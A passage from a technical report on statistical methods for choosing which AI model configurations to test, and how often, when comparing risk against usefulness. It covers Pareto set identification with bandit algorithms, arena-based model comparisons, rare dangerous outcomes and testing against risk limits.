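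EGE also treats a given difference as equally hard to detect on every measure, even when some measures are noisier. Once F is removed, E's gap of 0.08 is twice A's, so EGE decides on E first. Yet at 200 runs of each test, the probability of wrongly excluding E is 0.04, compared with 0.02 for A, because A's gap is on the risk test, where low rates vary less from sample to sample. Kone and colleagues suggest extending EGE to use gaps that account for variance.

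Another of their variants stops as soon as it has accepted k configurations, which saves runs when the evaluator needs only a few good options. It first accepts the configurations that are easiest to classify. In the running example with k = 1, it would reject F, accept E and stop, leaving the evaluator with the riskiest configuration in the Pareto set.

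## Stopping at a stated confidence

Elimination under a fixed budget finishes on schedule, but its error bounds are too loose to show how much to trust the answer. In a fixed-confidence procedure, the evaluator instead chooses an acceptable error probability δ, such as 0.05, and tests until the estimated Pareto set is right with probability at least 1 − δ. (In this section, δ is always an error probability, not a difference between scores.) The guarantee has to hold whatever the true rates are, because the evaluator doesn't know them. The number of runs is random because it depends on the test results, and a good procedure keeps it small.

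### Why repeated checks break an ordinary interval

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when the sample size is fixed in advance. The chance of error is higher for an evaluator who checks after every run and stops as soon as the intervals seem to show a difference. Suppose two configurations have the same true risk, and the evaluator declares a difference whenever the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With one check, the chance of declaring a false difference is 5%. With ten equally spaced checks it is 19%, with 100 it is 37%, and with 1,000 it is 53%. An evaluator who never stops checking is certain to find a false difference eventually.

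The remedy is to use intervals wide enough to be valid at every check at once. One way is to divide δ among the checks. With K configurations and d measures, the m-th check of each score gets an allowance of δ/(2Kdm²). The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only 1.64, so the total stays below δ however many checks there are. For success-or-failure tests, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the half-width of each interval:

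r = √( log(4Kdm²/δ) / (2n) )

In the running example, with δ = 0.05, the half-width at a first check after 200 runs is 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary 95% interval for C's risk. Part of the difference arises because the half-width from Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the success rate, even though estimates of low success rates are less noisy.

### From intervals to a stopping rule

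*Pareto Front Identification from Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Auer, Chiang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first bandit algorithm for this task, which uses such intervals. The algorithm tests all active configurations equally often. It drops a configuration when the intervals show that another dominates it, and accepts one when the intervals show that it is undominated and can't be needed to rule out another active configuration.

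Adaptive Pareto Exploration (APE), from Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification*, chooses each run separately:

1. For every pair of configurations and every test, calculate an always-valid interval for the difference between their true rates.
2. Confirm a configuration as undominated if, against each rival, it is better on at least one test by more than the interval's half-width.
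3. Among the unconfirmed configurations, find the one that could still turn out to be the most clearly undominated. Call it b.
4. Find the rival that is most likely to dominate b. Call it c.
5. Run whichever of b and c has had fewer runs.
6. Stop when every member of the observed Pareto set is confirmed and every other configuration has a rival that is better on both tests by more than the half-width.

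On 2,000 random problems with five candidates, APE needed 20 to 25% fewer runs than the 2016 algorithm when both used the same intervals. The upper limit on APE's runs grows with the sum of 1/gap² over the candidates, where the gap is the classification gap from the previous section.

### The fewest runs that could be enough

No procedure can keep the promise with fewer than a certain number of runs on average. crepon, Garivier and Koolen (2024), in *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits*, state the limit as

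average runs ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) × T*

The first factor is (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ), which is 2.65 for δ = 0.05. The second measures the difficulty of the problem:

1/T* = max over shares w of [ min over alternatives λ of Σ wₖ KL(νₖ, λₖ) ]

An alternative λ is any set of true scores with a different Pareto set. KL(νₖ, λₖ) is the average evidence against that alternative from one run of configuration k, whose actual score distribution is νₖ. The evaluator has to rule out even the alternative hardest to distinguish from the truth, so the best shares produce evidence against it fastest.

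For normal scores with known variances, 1/T* equals the best decay rate under a fixed budget. That rate was 0.00044 in the running example, so any procedure with 95% confidence needs about 6,000 pairs of runs on average.

Track-and-Stop is designed to reach this limit. After each run, it calculates the best share of runs for each configuration as if the observed rates were the true rates, and shifts its sampling towards those shares. It also guarantees every configuration some runs, in case the early estimates are wrong. It stops when the evidence against every alternative exceeds a threshold.

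Finding the hardest alternative is the difficult step. For making one Pareto member dominate another there is a simple formula. If the scores are normal with variance 1, the cost is

½ × w₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂) × Σ gap²

where the sum covers the measures on which the configuration to be dominated is currently ahead. There is no such formula for letting a dominated configuration escape all its rivals. crepon and colleagues' algorithm solves this part in time proportional to Kpᵈ per round, where p is the size of the Pareto set, rather than a time exponential in p. That is fast for two measures and slow for many.

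### Posterior draws and likelihood ratios

The PSIPS algorithm, from *Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling* (Kone, Jourdan and Kaufmann, 2024), avoids that calculation. It represents the current belief about the true scores as a normal distribution, widens it by a safety factor, and draws many plausible sets of scores from it. If every draw has the same Pareto set as the observed scores, testing stops. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses the next run to help rule out a draw with a different Pareto set.

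After 800 pairs of runs each on C and D, about 14% of draws from the unwidened belief would leave D undominated, so 100 draws would almost certainly include at least one that does. After 5,000 pairs each, the share is about 0.07%, and D would be dominated in all 100 draws about 93% of the time. Widening the belief delays stopping further. The guarantee holds only if the number of draws and the safety factor are chosen to suit δ, so an informal look at posterior draws doesn't provide one.

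PSIPS also handles correlated measures if the evaluator knows the correlation. As δ approaches zero, its average number of runs approaches the lower limit. Kone, Jourdan and Kaufmann point out that stopping rules based on elimination or on gaps, including those of APE and the 2016 algorithm, can't achieve this even with the best possible allocation.

Simulation researchers reached a related stopping rule through the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test computes the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses, updates it after every observation, and stops when it strongly favours one of them. Generalized versions replace unknown quantities with their best-fitting values under each hypothesis. In *Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Multiple-Objective Ranking and Selection*, Wang and Wan (2017) used a generalized test to build a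 fully sequential procedure with a guaranteed probability of identifying the Pareto set. Few procedures like it exist, since most simulation work on several measures assumes a fixed budget.

### How long C and D would take

C's advantage over D is 0.02 on risk, and this comparison determines how long the pair takes. The variances of one risk run are σ_C² = 0.09 and σ_D² = 0.1056. If C and D were the only configurations and their scores were normal, the lower limit would be

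2.65 × 2(σ_C + σ_D)² / 0.02² = about 5,200 runs in total, or 2,600 each.

This is more than the 1,500 runs each that would reduce the chance of missing C's dominance to 5%. An evaluator would need to know the true gaps in advance to plan for 1,500, while a fixed-confidence procedure also has to be right when the gaps are smaller or reversed.

With n runs on each of two configurations, APE's half-width for normal scores is

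β = 2√( (x + log x + 2 log(4 + log n)) × (σ_C² + σ_D²) / n )

where x is half of log(30/δ), or 3.20. The 30 is the number of comparisons: 15 pairs of configurations on two tests. The expression x + log x approximates a more complicated function in the original. APE can rule D out once β is below 0.02, which takes about 19,000 runs of each test on each of C and D if the observed rates equal the true ones. Treating the scores as normal makes this guarantee approximate. If the evaluator assumes only that each score lies between 0 and 1, both variances become 0.25 and the number rises to about 49,000.

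| Method | Assumption | Runs on each of C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | the risks differ by 0.02, in an unknown direction | 650 |
| Lower limit | normal scores, any gap | 2,600 |
| APE | normal scores, known variances | 19,000 |
| APE | scores between 0 and 1 | 49,000 |

Wald's test is so much faster because it assumes a gap of at least 0.02. If the true gap is smaller, the guarantee no longer holds.

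APE's proven upper limit is far higher, at about 1.4 million pairs of runs for the whole example under the weaker assumption in the last row.

### Accepting an approximate answer

Much of this effort goes into distinctions that may not matter to the evaluator. Auer and colleagues therefore require the returned set to contain the whole true Pareto set, but let it also include near-optimal configurations, those that would be undominated if they improved by ε on every measure. This suits a first safety screening, because with probability 1 − δ the evaluator loses no member of the true set.

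The number of runs saved depends on how ε compares with the gap. D's gap is 0.02, so APE can accept D as a permitted extra only when β is below ε − 0.02. With ε = 0.03, β must fall below 0.01, which takes more runs than ruling D out, so the tolerance saves no runs on D. With ε = 0.05, β only has to fall below 0.03, and the runs on each of C and D drop from about 19,000 to about 8,200.

A second relaxation lets the evaluator leave out a Pareto member if a returned configuration is at most slightly worse on every measure. On random problems with five candidates and two measures, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert found that this cut the number of runs by up to 86%, while the returned sets still contained more than 90% of the Pareto members. The relaxation is less suitable when one measure is a risk, because a tolerance of 0.05 would let the evaluator drop A in favour of B, as with an indifference zone.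 Separate tolerances for the two tests would help, but the published limit on runs then depends on the smaller tolerance.

The evaluator can also ask for at most k members of the Pareto set. The next table gives the average number of runs on the same kind of random problem, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005. The true set had 2.3 members on average.

| Maximum number returned | Average runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 811 |
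| 2 | 39,530 |
| 3 | 109,020 |
| 5 (no restriction) | 150,844 |

Confirming one member takes few samples because the procedure can pick whichever is easiest to confirm. In the running example that is E, the riskiest member, as it was for elimination with k = 1.

An evaluator can check these stopping conditions simultaneously on the same data. With APE, the evaluator can stop when the first condition is met or continue towards a more complete answer, without weakening the guarantee.

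### Language models compared by their users

*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, October 2026) applied fixed confidence to language models. Its data came from Arena, where a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The objectives were kinds of task, such as code, mathematics and creative writing.

Pairwise votes don't directly give each model a score, so the algorithm, VB-EGE, uses Borda scores. A model's Borda score on an objective is its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Under the usual statistical model of such votes, ordering the models by Borda score on each objective gives the same order as their underlying quality, so the Pareto set is the same.

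VB-EGE combines the elimination rule from the previous section with always-valid intervals. It works in phases, and each phase increases the active models' total comparisons roughly fourfold. Within a phase, it settles the model with the largest estimated gap, as long as that gap exceeds four half-widths, and then recalculates the remaining gaps. Settled models remain available as opponents, because removing them would change what the Borda scores mean.

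Shan and colleagues set δ = 0.05 and ran 100 trials on each of three datasets. The last column compares VB-EGE with the same rule without elimination.

| Dataset | Models | Objectives | Recorded votes | Average comparisons with VB-EGE | Without elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 35 | 5 | 73,135 | 86.8 million | 16.5 times as many |
| SearchArena | 8 | 9 | 4,305 | 124.3 million | 4.0 times as many |
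| VisionArena | 12 | 8 | 23,458 | 8.8 million | 4.6 times as many |

All 300 trials returned the right set. Elimination saved many comparisons here, but it made almost no difference on artificial problems where all the dominated models were equally hard to classify. The size of the saving also depends on the baseline. On SearchArena, a method that fitted a statistical model to evenly spread comparisons needed only 1.2 times as many comparisons as VB-EGE, though that method's stopping rule has no proven guarantee.

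The number of comparisons exceeds the number of recorded votes because each trial drew votes from the records with replacement. On SearchArena, a trial drew each vote about 29,000 times on average. The "right" answer was the Pareto set of the same records, which anyone with the records could calculate directly. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the algorithm, but weak evidence about which models users in general prefer. SearchArena has only about 120 votes per model and objective, so each Borda score has a standard error of roughly 0.05, about ten times the smallest classification gap of 0.005.

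The results also depend on how ties are counted. The main experiment discarded votes for "tie" or "both bad", which made up 28% to 38% of the records. Counting them as half a win for each model added a fourth model to Arena's Pareto set of three. On VisionArena the set stayed the same, but the smallest gap shrank from 0.022 to 0.006 and the average number of comparisons rose 13-fold.

### The price of the guarantee

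The guarantees are conservative. VB-EGE was correct in all 300 trials, which would have had about a one in five million chance of happening if its error rate had been 5%. APE's error rate was well below its target even though Kone, Kaufmann and Richert left out the correction for the number of comparisons in their experiments. *New multi-objective ranking and selection procedures for discrete stochastic simulation problems* reports that, for procedures with an indifference zone, the observed probability of a correct selection also exceeded the target in all four of its case studies. This unneeded accuracy requires extra runs. If VB-EGE were applied directly to the success rates in the running example with its default settings, it would need about 350,000 runs of each test on each of C and D to separate them.

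The cost can exceed any realistic budget. Doing 19,000 risk runs on each of C and D would cost between $760,000 and $3.8 million, at the earlier estimate of $20 to $100 per full-length hacking attempt.

The evaluator also can't know in advance how many comparisons will be needed, because the number depends on the unknown gaps. On one family of artificial problems, VB-EGE needed 448 billion comparisons on average, with a standard error of 369 billion, which suggests that a few problems with near-ties dominated the average. Shan and colleagues also adapted Track-and-Stop to pairwise votes. In two of their 28 settings, about 2% of Track-and-Stop trials reached a cap of 10¹⁸ comparisons without stopping. Track-and-Stop needed more comparisons than VB-EGE in 27 of the 28 settings, but their version relied on approximations and may not show what the approach can achieve.

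If candidates are exactly tied, a procedure without a tolerance may never stop. Hong, Fan and Luo explain this by analogy with a statistical test. At the boundary between two hypotheses, the probabilities of wrongly choosing one and wrongly choosing the other add up to one, so they can't both be below 5%. Bechhofer's indifference zone avoids the boundary by limiting the guarantee of a correct choice to cases where the gaps between candidates are large enough. The guarantee doesn't cover closer candidates, and in some counterexamples a procedure that meets it fails to choose a nearly best candidate reliably.

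A tolerance for near-optimal extras avoids this gap in the guarantee, because including either of two tied configurations then counts as correct. If C and D had the same risk of 0.10, APE with ε = 0.05 would reach a decision on the pair after about 2,700 runs each. An evaluator whose list includes a filter that may never trigger on the usefulness test should set a tolerance before testing.

### What the evaluator can report

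If testing finishes, the evaluator can report the Pareto set together with δ, any tolerance, the definition of dominance and the number of runs. The 95% is how often the procedure is right across repeated evaluations, not the probability that this particular set is correct. Any intervals in the report should come from the procedure itself, since ordinary intervals are not valid when the stopping time depends on the data.

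If the deadline comes first, always-valid intervals still support a partial answer. Suppose the evaluator has to stop after 5,000 pairs of runs on each configuration, and the observed rates equal the true ones. The normal version of APE's intervals then confirms that A, B and E belong to the set and that F is dominated. C and D remain undecided, but at least one of them belongs to the set, because the intervals show that none of the other four dominates C. The evaluator can report all these statements with 95% joint confidence.

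The stated confidence covers only sampling error. In the earlier example of weak elicitation, the procedure would report that C dominates D after enough runs, even though C's true risk is higher.

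## Dividing runs between separate risk and usefulness tests

Most of the procedures so far assign runs in pairs, one risk test and one usefulness test on the same configuration. That suits a simulation in which every run yields every measure. But AI evaluators usually test risk and usefulness separately, and a full-length hacking attempt can cost thousands of times as much as a short question. The evaluator can choose a different number of runs for each test on each configuration, so six configurations and two tests give 12 numbers to choose.

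Few methods choose separately how many runs each objective gets. CoPSI, from Xue and colleagues, allows for costs that differ between configurations but takes all measures from each run. The arena method of Shan and colleagues queries one objective at a time but compares each remaining model the same number of times on every objective.

### MOCBA-B

MOCBA-B, from Zhao and colleagues, is a version of MOCBA for success-or-failure tests that can sample a single test of a single configuration. It replaces the normal approximation with the Bernoulli distribution, which describes one yes-or-no outcome. If the true success rate is q, the probability of observing a rate near x falls exponentially with the number of runs, and the exponent per run is

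I(x) = x log(x/q) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − q))

For noise to reverse the order of two configurations on a test, their observed rates have to meet somewhere between the true ones. The likeliest meeting point determines how fast the probability of a reversal falls. With n runs on each configuration, it shrinks roughly like e^(−nG), where

G = −2 log( √(q₁q₂) + √((1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)) )

and q₁ and q₂ are the two true rates. Call nG the evidence for that comparison.

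The evidence from the two tests combines differently for each kind of error. D wrongly removes C from the estimated set only if D looks better on both tests, so the evidence against this error adds up across the tests. D can wrongly enter the set by looking better than C on just one test, so the test with less evidence determines how quickly this error becomes less likely as runs are added.

Other rivals complicate the exact probability, as before. Zhao and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound on the decay rate, which counts only the strongest rival of each dominated configuration. Their procedure has three stages:

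1. Run every test equally often on every configuration.
2. Find the configuration whose status has the least evidence behind it, and the rival responsible. Run every test once on both, and repeat until this stage's budget is gone.
3. Find the same two configurations. If the doubtful one is in the estimated Pareto set, run every test on both. If it is outside, run only the test on which its rival's advantage is least certain.

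MOCBA-B leaves the choice of a single test until last because the early estimates are too noisy to guide it. In the running example, suppose stage 3 starts after 200 runs of each test on each configuration, and the observed rates equal the true ones. The evidence is 0.20 that C is safer than D and 0.37 that C is more useful. No other comparison that matters has evidence below 0.20, so MOCBA-B runs only the risk test on C and D until each has had about 360 risk runs in total.

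Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure on four random problems, each with five measures and 10 designs, five of which were in the Pareto set. They divided a budget of 15,000 runs into 1,000, 10,000 and 4,000 for the three stages, and repeated each experiment 10,000 times. MOCBA-B found the exact set clearly more often than equal allocation. It did almost as well as an allocation calculated from the true rates, and did better on the problem where all failure rates were below 0.5. This is possible because the calculated allocation is optimal only for the bound, and only in the limit of a large budget.

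The experiments provide little evidence about the value of choosing single tests. Only the last 4,000 runs could go to one test at a time, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare the procedure with a version that lacked the third stage. Every run used the same amount of the budget. They also do not establish how fast the procedure's error falls.

### How many risk runs for each usefulness run

The normal approximation makes the best ratio for C and D easy to calculate. Give both configurations the same number of runs on a given test, which is close to optimal because their variances are similar. The evidence per run on each is then gap² / (2 × sum of the variances):

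| Test | Gap | Sum of the variances | Evidence per run on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.02 | 0.1956 | 0.00102 |
| Usefulness | 0.04 | 0.4344 | 0.00184 |

The exact Bernoulli formula gives the same figures to this precision.

To keep D out of the set, the evaluator wants to make the smaller of the two totals as large as possible. Moving runs to the test with less evidence raises the smaller total, so the best division makes the totals equal. That requires 0.00184 / 0.00102, or about 1.8, risk runs for every usefulness run. This division achieves the same decay rate with 22% fewer runs than an equal split.

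*When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares runs that reveal all M measures with runs that reveal only one, for normally distributed scores and a stated confidence level. It shows that the theoretical minimum number of runs is between one and M times as large when each run reveals one measure. The minimum is M times as large when one of two candidates is better by the same amount on every measure, because each measure then needs equally many runs. For C and D, the factor is about 1.56 instead of 2 because the usefulness gap is easier to detect than the risk gap.

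### What costs change

The ratio of 1.8 doesn't depend on what the tests cost. Even if a risk run costs $50 and a usefulness run costs two cents, once the usefulness test has as much evidence as the risk test, more usefulness runs don't raise the minimum of the two. For a 2.5% chance of error on each test, C and D each need 1,879 risk runs and 1,043 usefulness runs. In total, that costs about $117 if every run costs two cents and about $188,000 if a risk run costs $50.

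This argument is about decay rates, however, and at ordinary error levels an evaluator can do better. All three divisions below give D a 4.9% chance of looking better than C on at least one test:

| Division | Risk runs on each | Usefulness runs on each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal evidence | 1,879 | 1,043 | $188,000 |
| Equal runs | 1,500 | 1,500 | $150,000 |
| Many usefulness runs | 1,333 | 5,000 | $133,500 |

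When both tests have equal evidence, half of the tolerated error comes from the usefulness test. Removing that half adds almost nothing to the cost of testing and lets the evaluator accept more error from the more expensive risk test, which saves 29% here. The saving shrinks as the target gets stricter, to about 6% for a one-in-a-million chance of error, which is why the decay rate doesn't reflect it.

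Costs matter much more if the evaluator mainly wants to avoid false exclusion, as in a first screening. D can exclude C only by looking better on both tests, so evidence from either test helps prevent this error, and the evaluator should spend on the test that provides more evidence per dollar. At these prices, a dollar spent on the usefulness test provides about 4,500 times as much evidence as a dollar spent on the risk test. The risk test would be the better choice only if a risk run cost less than 0.56 times as much as a usefulness run.

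After 200 runs of each test, the probability that D appears to dominate C is 0.05. Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 650 more usefulness runs on each of C and D, which cost $26. Using only risk runs would take about 1,100 more on each and cost about $110,000.

The usefulness test can't protect every configuration. C is more useful than B, so it can eliminate B only by looking safer by chance, and only risk runs make that less likely. The same is true of A. The configurations a safety evaluator would least like to lose therefore depend on the more expensive risk test.

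A second, cheaper risk test would help. Suppose the evaluator adds, as a third measure, a two-cent test of willingness to assist with harm, which B fails at a rate of 0.03 and C at 0.05. C would have to look better than B on both risk tests to appear to dominate it. The willingness test gives about half as much evidence per run as the original risk test, at 1/2,500 of the price. But an extra measure also gives every dominated configuration another way to look undominated.

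### Choosing one test at a time

Branke and Zhang's M-MOBA, which picks the runs most likely to change the observed Pareto set, has a version that samples single measures. It calculates the probability for each configuration-test pair and holds the configuration's other score fixed. After 200 runs of each test in the running example, these are the chances that 100 more runs of one test would change the set:

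| | Risk test | Usefulness test |
|---|---|---|
| C | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| D | 6.6% | 1.9% |

D's risk test gets the batch. No other configuration has a chance worth considering.

This calculation leaves out cost. *Knowledge Gradient for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Decoupled Evaluations* (Buckingham, Rojas Gonzalez and Branke, 2023) corrects for it by dividing the expected value of an evaluation by its price. If a risk run costs $50 and a usefulness run costs two cents, this correction puts the usefulness test far ahead in the table. The evaluator would buy usefulness runs until C and D each had a little over 400. Another batch would then be so unlikely to change anything that the risk test would be the better buy.

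Buckingham and colleagues searched a continuous range of designs and valued each evaluation by how much it should improve the best choice for decision-makers who weight the objectives differently. On artificial problems with two objectives, every algorithm they tried converged faster when it could evaluate the objectives separately. They expect the largest gains where the more expensive objective is also easier to learn. C and D are the opposite case, because they differ less on the risk test, which is the more expensive one.

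### Risks too rare to show up

Each of these rules needs estimates of the true rates, and most use the observed rates. That fails when a dangerous outcome is rare. Suppose that after 50 risk runs each, A has no successes and B has three. A's estimated success rate and variance are both zero, which implies that A can never succeed. B could then match A only by also having no successes in 50 runs, which has a probability of 0.94⁵⁰, or 4.5%. The Bernoulli formula gives the comparison 3.09 units of evidence, whereas the true rates would give 0.56. An allocation rule using the observed rates would therefore treat the comparison as nearly settled and assign runs to other comparisons.

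If neither configuration has succeeded, the same formula gives zero evidence, so MOCBA-B would keep testing both. The problem begins when one of them succeeds, because the other's lack of successes then looks like a large advantage.

A prior is the easiest remedy. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends a uniform one, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. A's estimate becomes 1/52, or 1.9%, and the evidence in the comparison with B drops to 1.01. The 95% interval for A then runs from 0.05% to 7.0%, which is much more sensible than an interval of zero width. So is the standard Wilson interval, which uses no prior and runs from 0 to 7.1%.

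The prior matters most when data are scarce. If a configuration's true risk is one in 10,000 and it has no successes in 200 runs, the uniform prior gives an estimate of about 0.5%, fifty times too high. Unequal testing also biases the comparison. A configuration with no successes in 500 runs gets an estimate of 0.2%, and one with none in 50 gets 1.9%, so the first appears safer only because the evaluator tested it more. A prior based on earlier models with similar safeguards would be more realistic, but the ranking would then depend partly on how similar the new configurations are to those models.

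Another remedy is to give every configuration a minimum number of runs, as Wu and Zhou do with an initial sample that is a fixed fraction of the budget. Whether that minimum is enough depends on the size of the risk. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator needs about 150 runs if the success rate is 2% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. At $50 a run, 3,000 runs would cost $150,000 per configuration.

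Comparing two rare risks takes even more runs. At the two-standard-error level, distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 100 runs on each configuration. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 11,500, because the comparison depends on the number of successes and so few runs produce one.

*Best Arm Identification in Rare Events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) studies a single-measure version of this problem. Its main application is online advertising, where most people who see an advertisement buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The algorithm gives every candidate at least about √t of the first t runs. With 10,000 runs, that minimum is about 100 per candidate, too few to expect even one success at a rate of 0.1%. The algorithm also treats the counts of rare outcomes as Poisson, a standard distribution for rare events. This made it 6 to 12 times faster to compute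 than an existing method, but it used 1% to 13% more runs. It therefore saves only computing time, which is seldom the main constraint when one test run costs $50.

Their method also needs a known upper limit on the size of an outcome, as would a risk test that weights each success by its severity. After 3,000 runs without an incident, an incident rate of 0.1% is still plausible, so without a limit on how bad an incident could be, the expected harm has no limit either.

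Graded scores give more information per run than pass/fail scores. Suppose a dangerous task has four stages, and a configuration that fails one can't go on to the next. If A passes each stage with probability 0.376 and B with probability 0.495, they complete the task in 2% and 6% of runs, as in the running example. Counting completed stages gives about 2.3 times as much evidence per run as counting full successes. It also produces nonzero scores long before anything dangerous happens.

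But graded scores help only if progress on the early stages predicts success on the last one. In Anthropic's Firefox test, counting partial successes as well as full exploits hid most of the difference between two models. Graded scores also need a different formula from MOCBA-B's, because their variance can't be calculated from their average alone.

### Repeated runs on one item

The running example uses a new item for every run. Real risk tests often have few items and several attempts at each, and attempts at the same item tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on one item and each item gets k runs, then n runs are worth only

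n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose C's 200 risk runs are five attempts at each of 40 items, with ρ = 0.5. They are worth 67 independent runs, and the standard error of C's risk score rises from 0.021 to 0.037. Further attempts at the same 40 items could never be worth more than 80 independent runs in total.

The best division between the tests changes too. If the risk test has this structure and the usefulness test uses a new item for each run, C and D need 5.4 risk runs for every usefulness run instead of 1.8. A rule that counts all runs as independent would stop the risk test at a third of the necessary number. (This applies only if the evaluator wants the rate over a wider pool of tasks, not just these 40.)

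New items cost money to write, so some repetition can still be worthwhile. If a new item adds c to the cost of testing a configuration and a run costs r, the most precise score for a given budget comes from about

k = √( (c/r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

runs per item. With $500 for an item, $50 for a run and ρ = 0.5, that is about three. With ρ = 0.2 it is about six.

The evaluator can estimate the effect of repetition from the data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* takes from Miller a method that adds a correction to the squared standard error. To calculate the correction, the evaluator multiplies the deviations from the overall average for every ordered pair of runs on the same item, sums these products, and divides by the squared number of runs. On small datasets, the resulting intervals still contained the true value less often than they should. With no successes at all, every deviation is zero and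 so is the corrected standard error. No successes in 200 independent runs would put a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on the risk. If the 200 runs are five attempts at each of 40 items and the attempts at each item always agree, the limit is 7.2%. The evaluator can't tell from a record with no successes which limit is closer to the truth.

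## Risk as a limit or a weight

The procedures so far all search for the Pareto set. But a developer usually deploys only one of its members, and choosing that one requires a judgement about how much extra risk a gain in usefulness is worth. The evaluator can leave this judgement to the developer and report the whole set. Alternatively, the evaluator can build it into the testing, as a limit on risk or as a weight in a combined score. In the running example, the three targets give these answers:

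| Target | Answer |
|---|---|
| The whole Pareto set | A, B, C and E |
| The most useful configuration with a risk of at most 0.11 | C |
| The highest value of usefulness − w × risk | E if w is below 0.53, C up to 2, B up to 3, A above 3 |

The choice of target also changes which configurations need testing. The next table shows the shares of the budget that make the probability of a wrong answer fall fastest. The shares are calculated from the true rates, as before, and one unit of budget is one pair of runs.

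| Configuration | Whole set | Limit of 0.11 | Score with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| B | 4.9% | 3.5% | 36.6% |
| C | 40.8% | 81.9% | 39.7% |
| D | 44.2% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| E | 2.5% | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| F | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

With the limit, most runs go to C because its risk is only 0.01 below the limit of 0.11. D needs far fewer runs than before, since it can be selected only if it appears both safe enough and more useful than C. With the weighted score, B becomes the main alternative to C, with a score only 0.04 behind.

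### Reporting the whole set

The best argument for finding the whole Pareto set is that nobody has to choose a trade-off before seeing the options. Ties aside, the winner under any risk limit or positive weight is in the set. One evaluation can therefore serve a developer and a regulator who disagree, and it remains useful if either changes their mind.

The main objection is that the Pareto set may contain a system too dangerous to deploy. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025) point out in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* that a candidate can do very badly on one measure and still belong to the set because it does well on another. For example, a configuration with a risk of 0.90 and a usefulness of 0.79 would join the set if the evaluator added it, because no other configuration is as useful.

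The developer can still apply a risk limit after finding the non-dominated set. Any configuration that dominates a permitted one has equal or lower risk, so it is permitted too, and the limit removes members from the set without adding any. A limit of 0.11, for example, leaves A, B and C. A limit on something outside the comparison, such as price, could add members. If C were too expensive, D would take its place.

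### Setting a limit on risk

A limit makes sense when the people exposed to the harm don't share the benefits. Under a weighted score, a large enough gain in usefulness can justify any level of risk, while a limit rules that out. A developer can also announce a limit before testing, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit a favoured product.

Confirming that a configuration is below the limit can be expensive. At one-sided 95% confidence, the upper end of the interval for C's risk is 1.645 standard errors above the observed rate. If the observed rate is exactly 0.10, the upper end falls to 0.11 after

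n = 1.645² × 0.09 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400 risk runs.

The observed rate will be above 0.10 about half the time, so C has only an even chance of passing with that many runs. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 10,000 runs. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 0.15, the same formula gives about 100 runs.

The second objection is that a limit can allow a configuration with a risk of 0.109 and exclude one with a risk of 0.111, even though nobody would notice the difference in use.

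Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints*, offer a partial reply with a procedure for success-or-failure tests. Each risk run is paired with a simulated coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the limit, here 0.11. The evaluator keeps a running total of successes minus heads. The configuration passes if the total reaches −H and fails if it reaches +H. H is the smallest whole number for which

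1 / (1 + θ^H) ≤ the allowed probability of error.

The tolerance θ is a ratio of odds, where the odds of a rate p are p/(1 − p). If the odds of a configuration's true risk are within a factor θ of the odds of the limit, either verdict counts as correct.

The odds for a risk of 0.11 are 1.112 times those for 0.10, so an evaluator who wants a reliable verdict on C needs a θ of at most 1.112. With a 5% error probability, H is 28 and C takes about 2,500 runs on average. C passes in 95% of evaluations and D in 6%. A configuration with a risk of 0.109 would pass in 57% and one with 0.111 in 43%, a fairly small difference given that only the first is within the limit.

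This tolerance can also let a configuration just above 0.11 pass almost half the time, which may be unacceptable for a safety limit. To prevent that, the evaluator can test against a stricter working limit of about 0.105, chosen so that C passes and anything at 0.11 or above fails, each with 95% probability. Testing C then takes about 10,300 runs on average.

Working directly with successes and failures helps when risks are low. Kim and colleagues compared their procedure with an older one for normally distributed data, which has to average runs in batches. In the hardest cases, the older procedure needed batches of at least 100 runs to reach its stated confidence at every rate they tried. The main difficulty was at low rates, such as 0.01.

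An evaluator can also check several limits with the same runs. Because the procedure uses the same random numbers for every limit, a configuration that passes at 0.05 also passes at 0.10. Only the nearest limit on each side of the true rate is likely to cause an error, so the evaluator has to split the allowed error at most two ways per measure, however many limits there are.

Testing unnecessary limits still takes extra runs. In one experiment with 100 candidates and two measures, the best candidate had a rate of 0.01 on both measures and the others had 0.50. Checking all 48 limits from 0.02 to 0.49 took 162,138 observations. Starting at 0.25, with the option of moving the limit later, took 10,256. The difference was so large because only the best candidate met the first limit, while the full check required distinguishing rates of 0.50 from a limit of 0.49. Kim and colleagues have no proof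 that the confidence level holds when the evaluator adds limits later, although it did in their experiments.

### Why checking the limit first can waste runs

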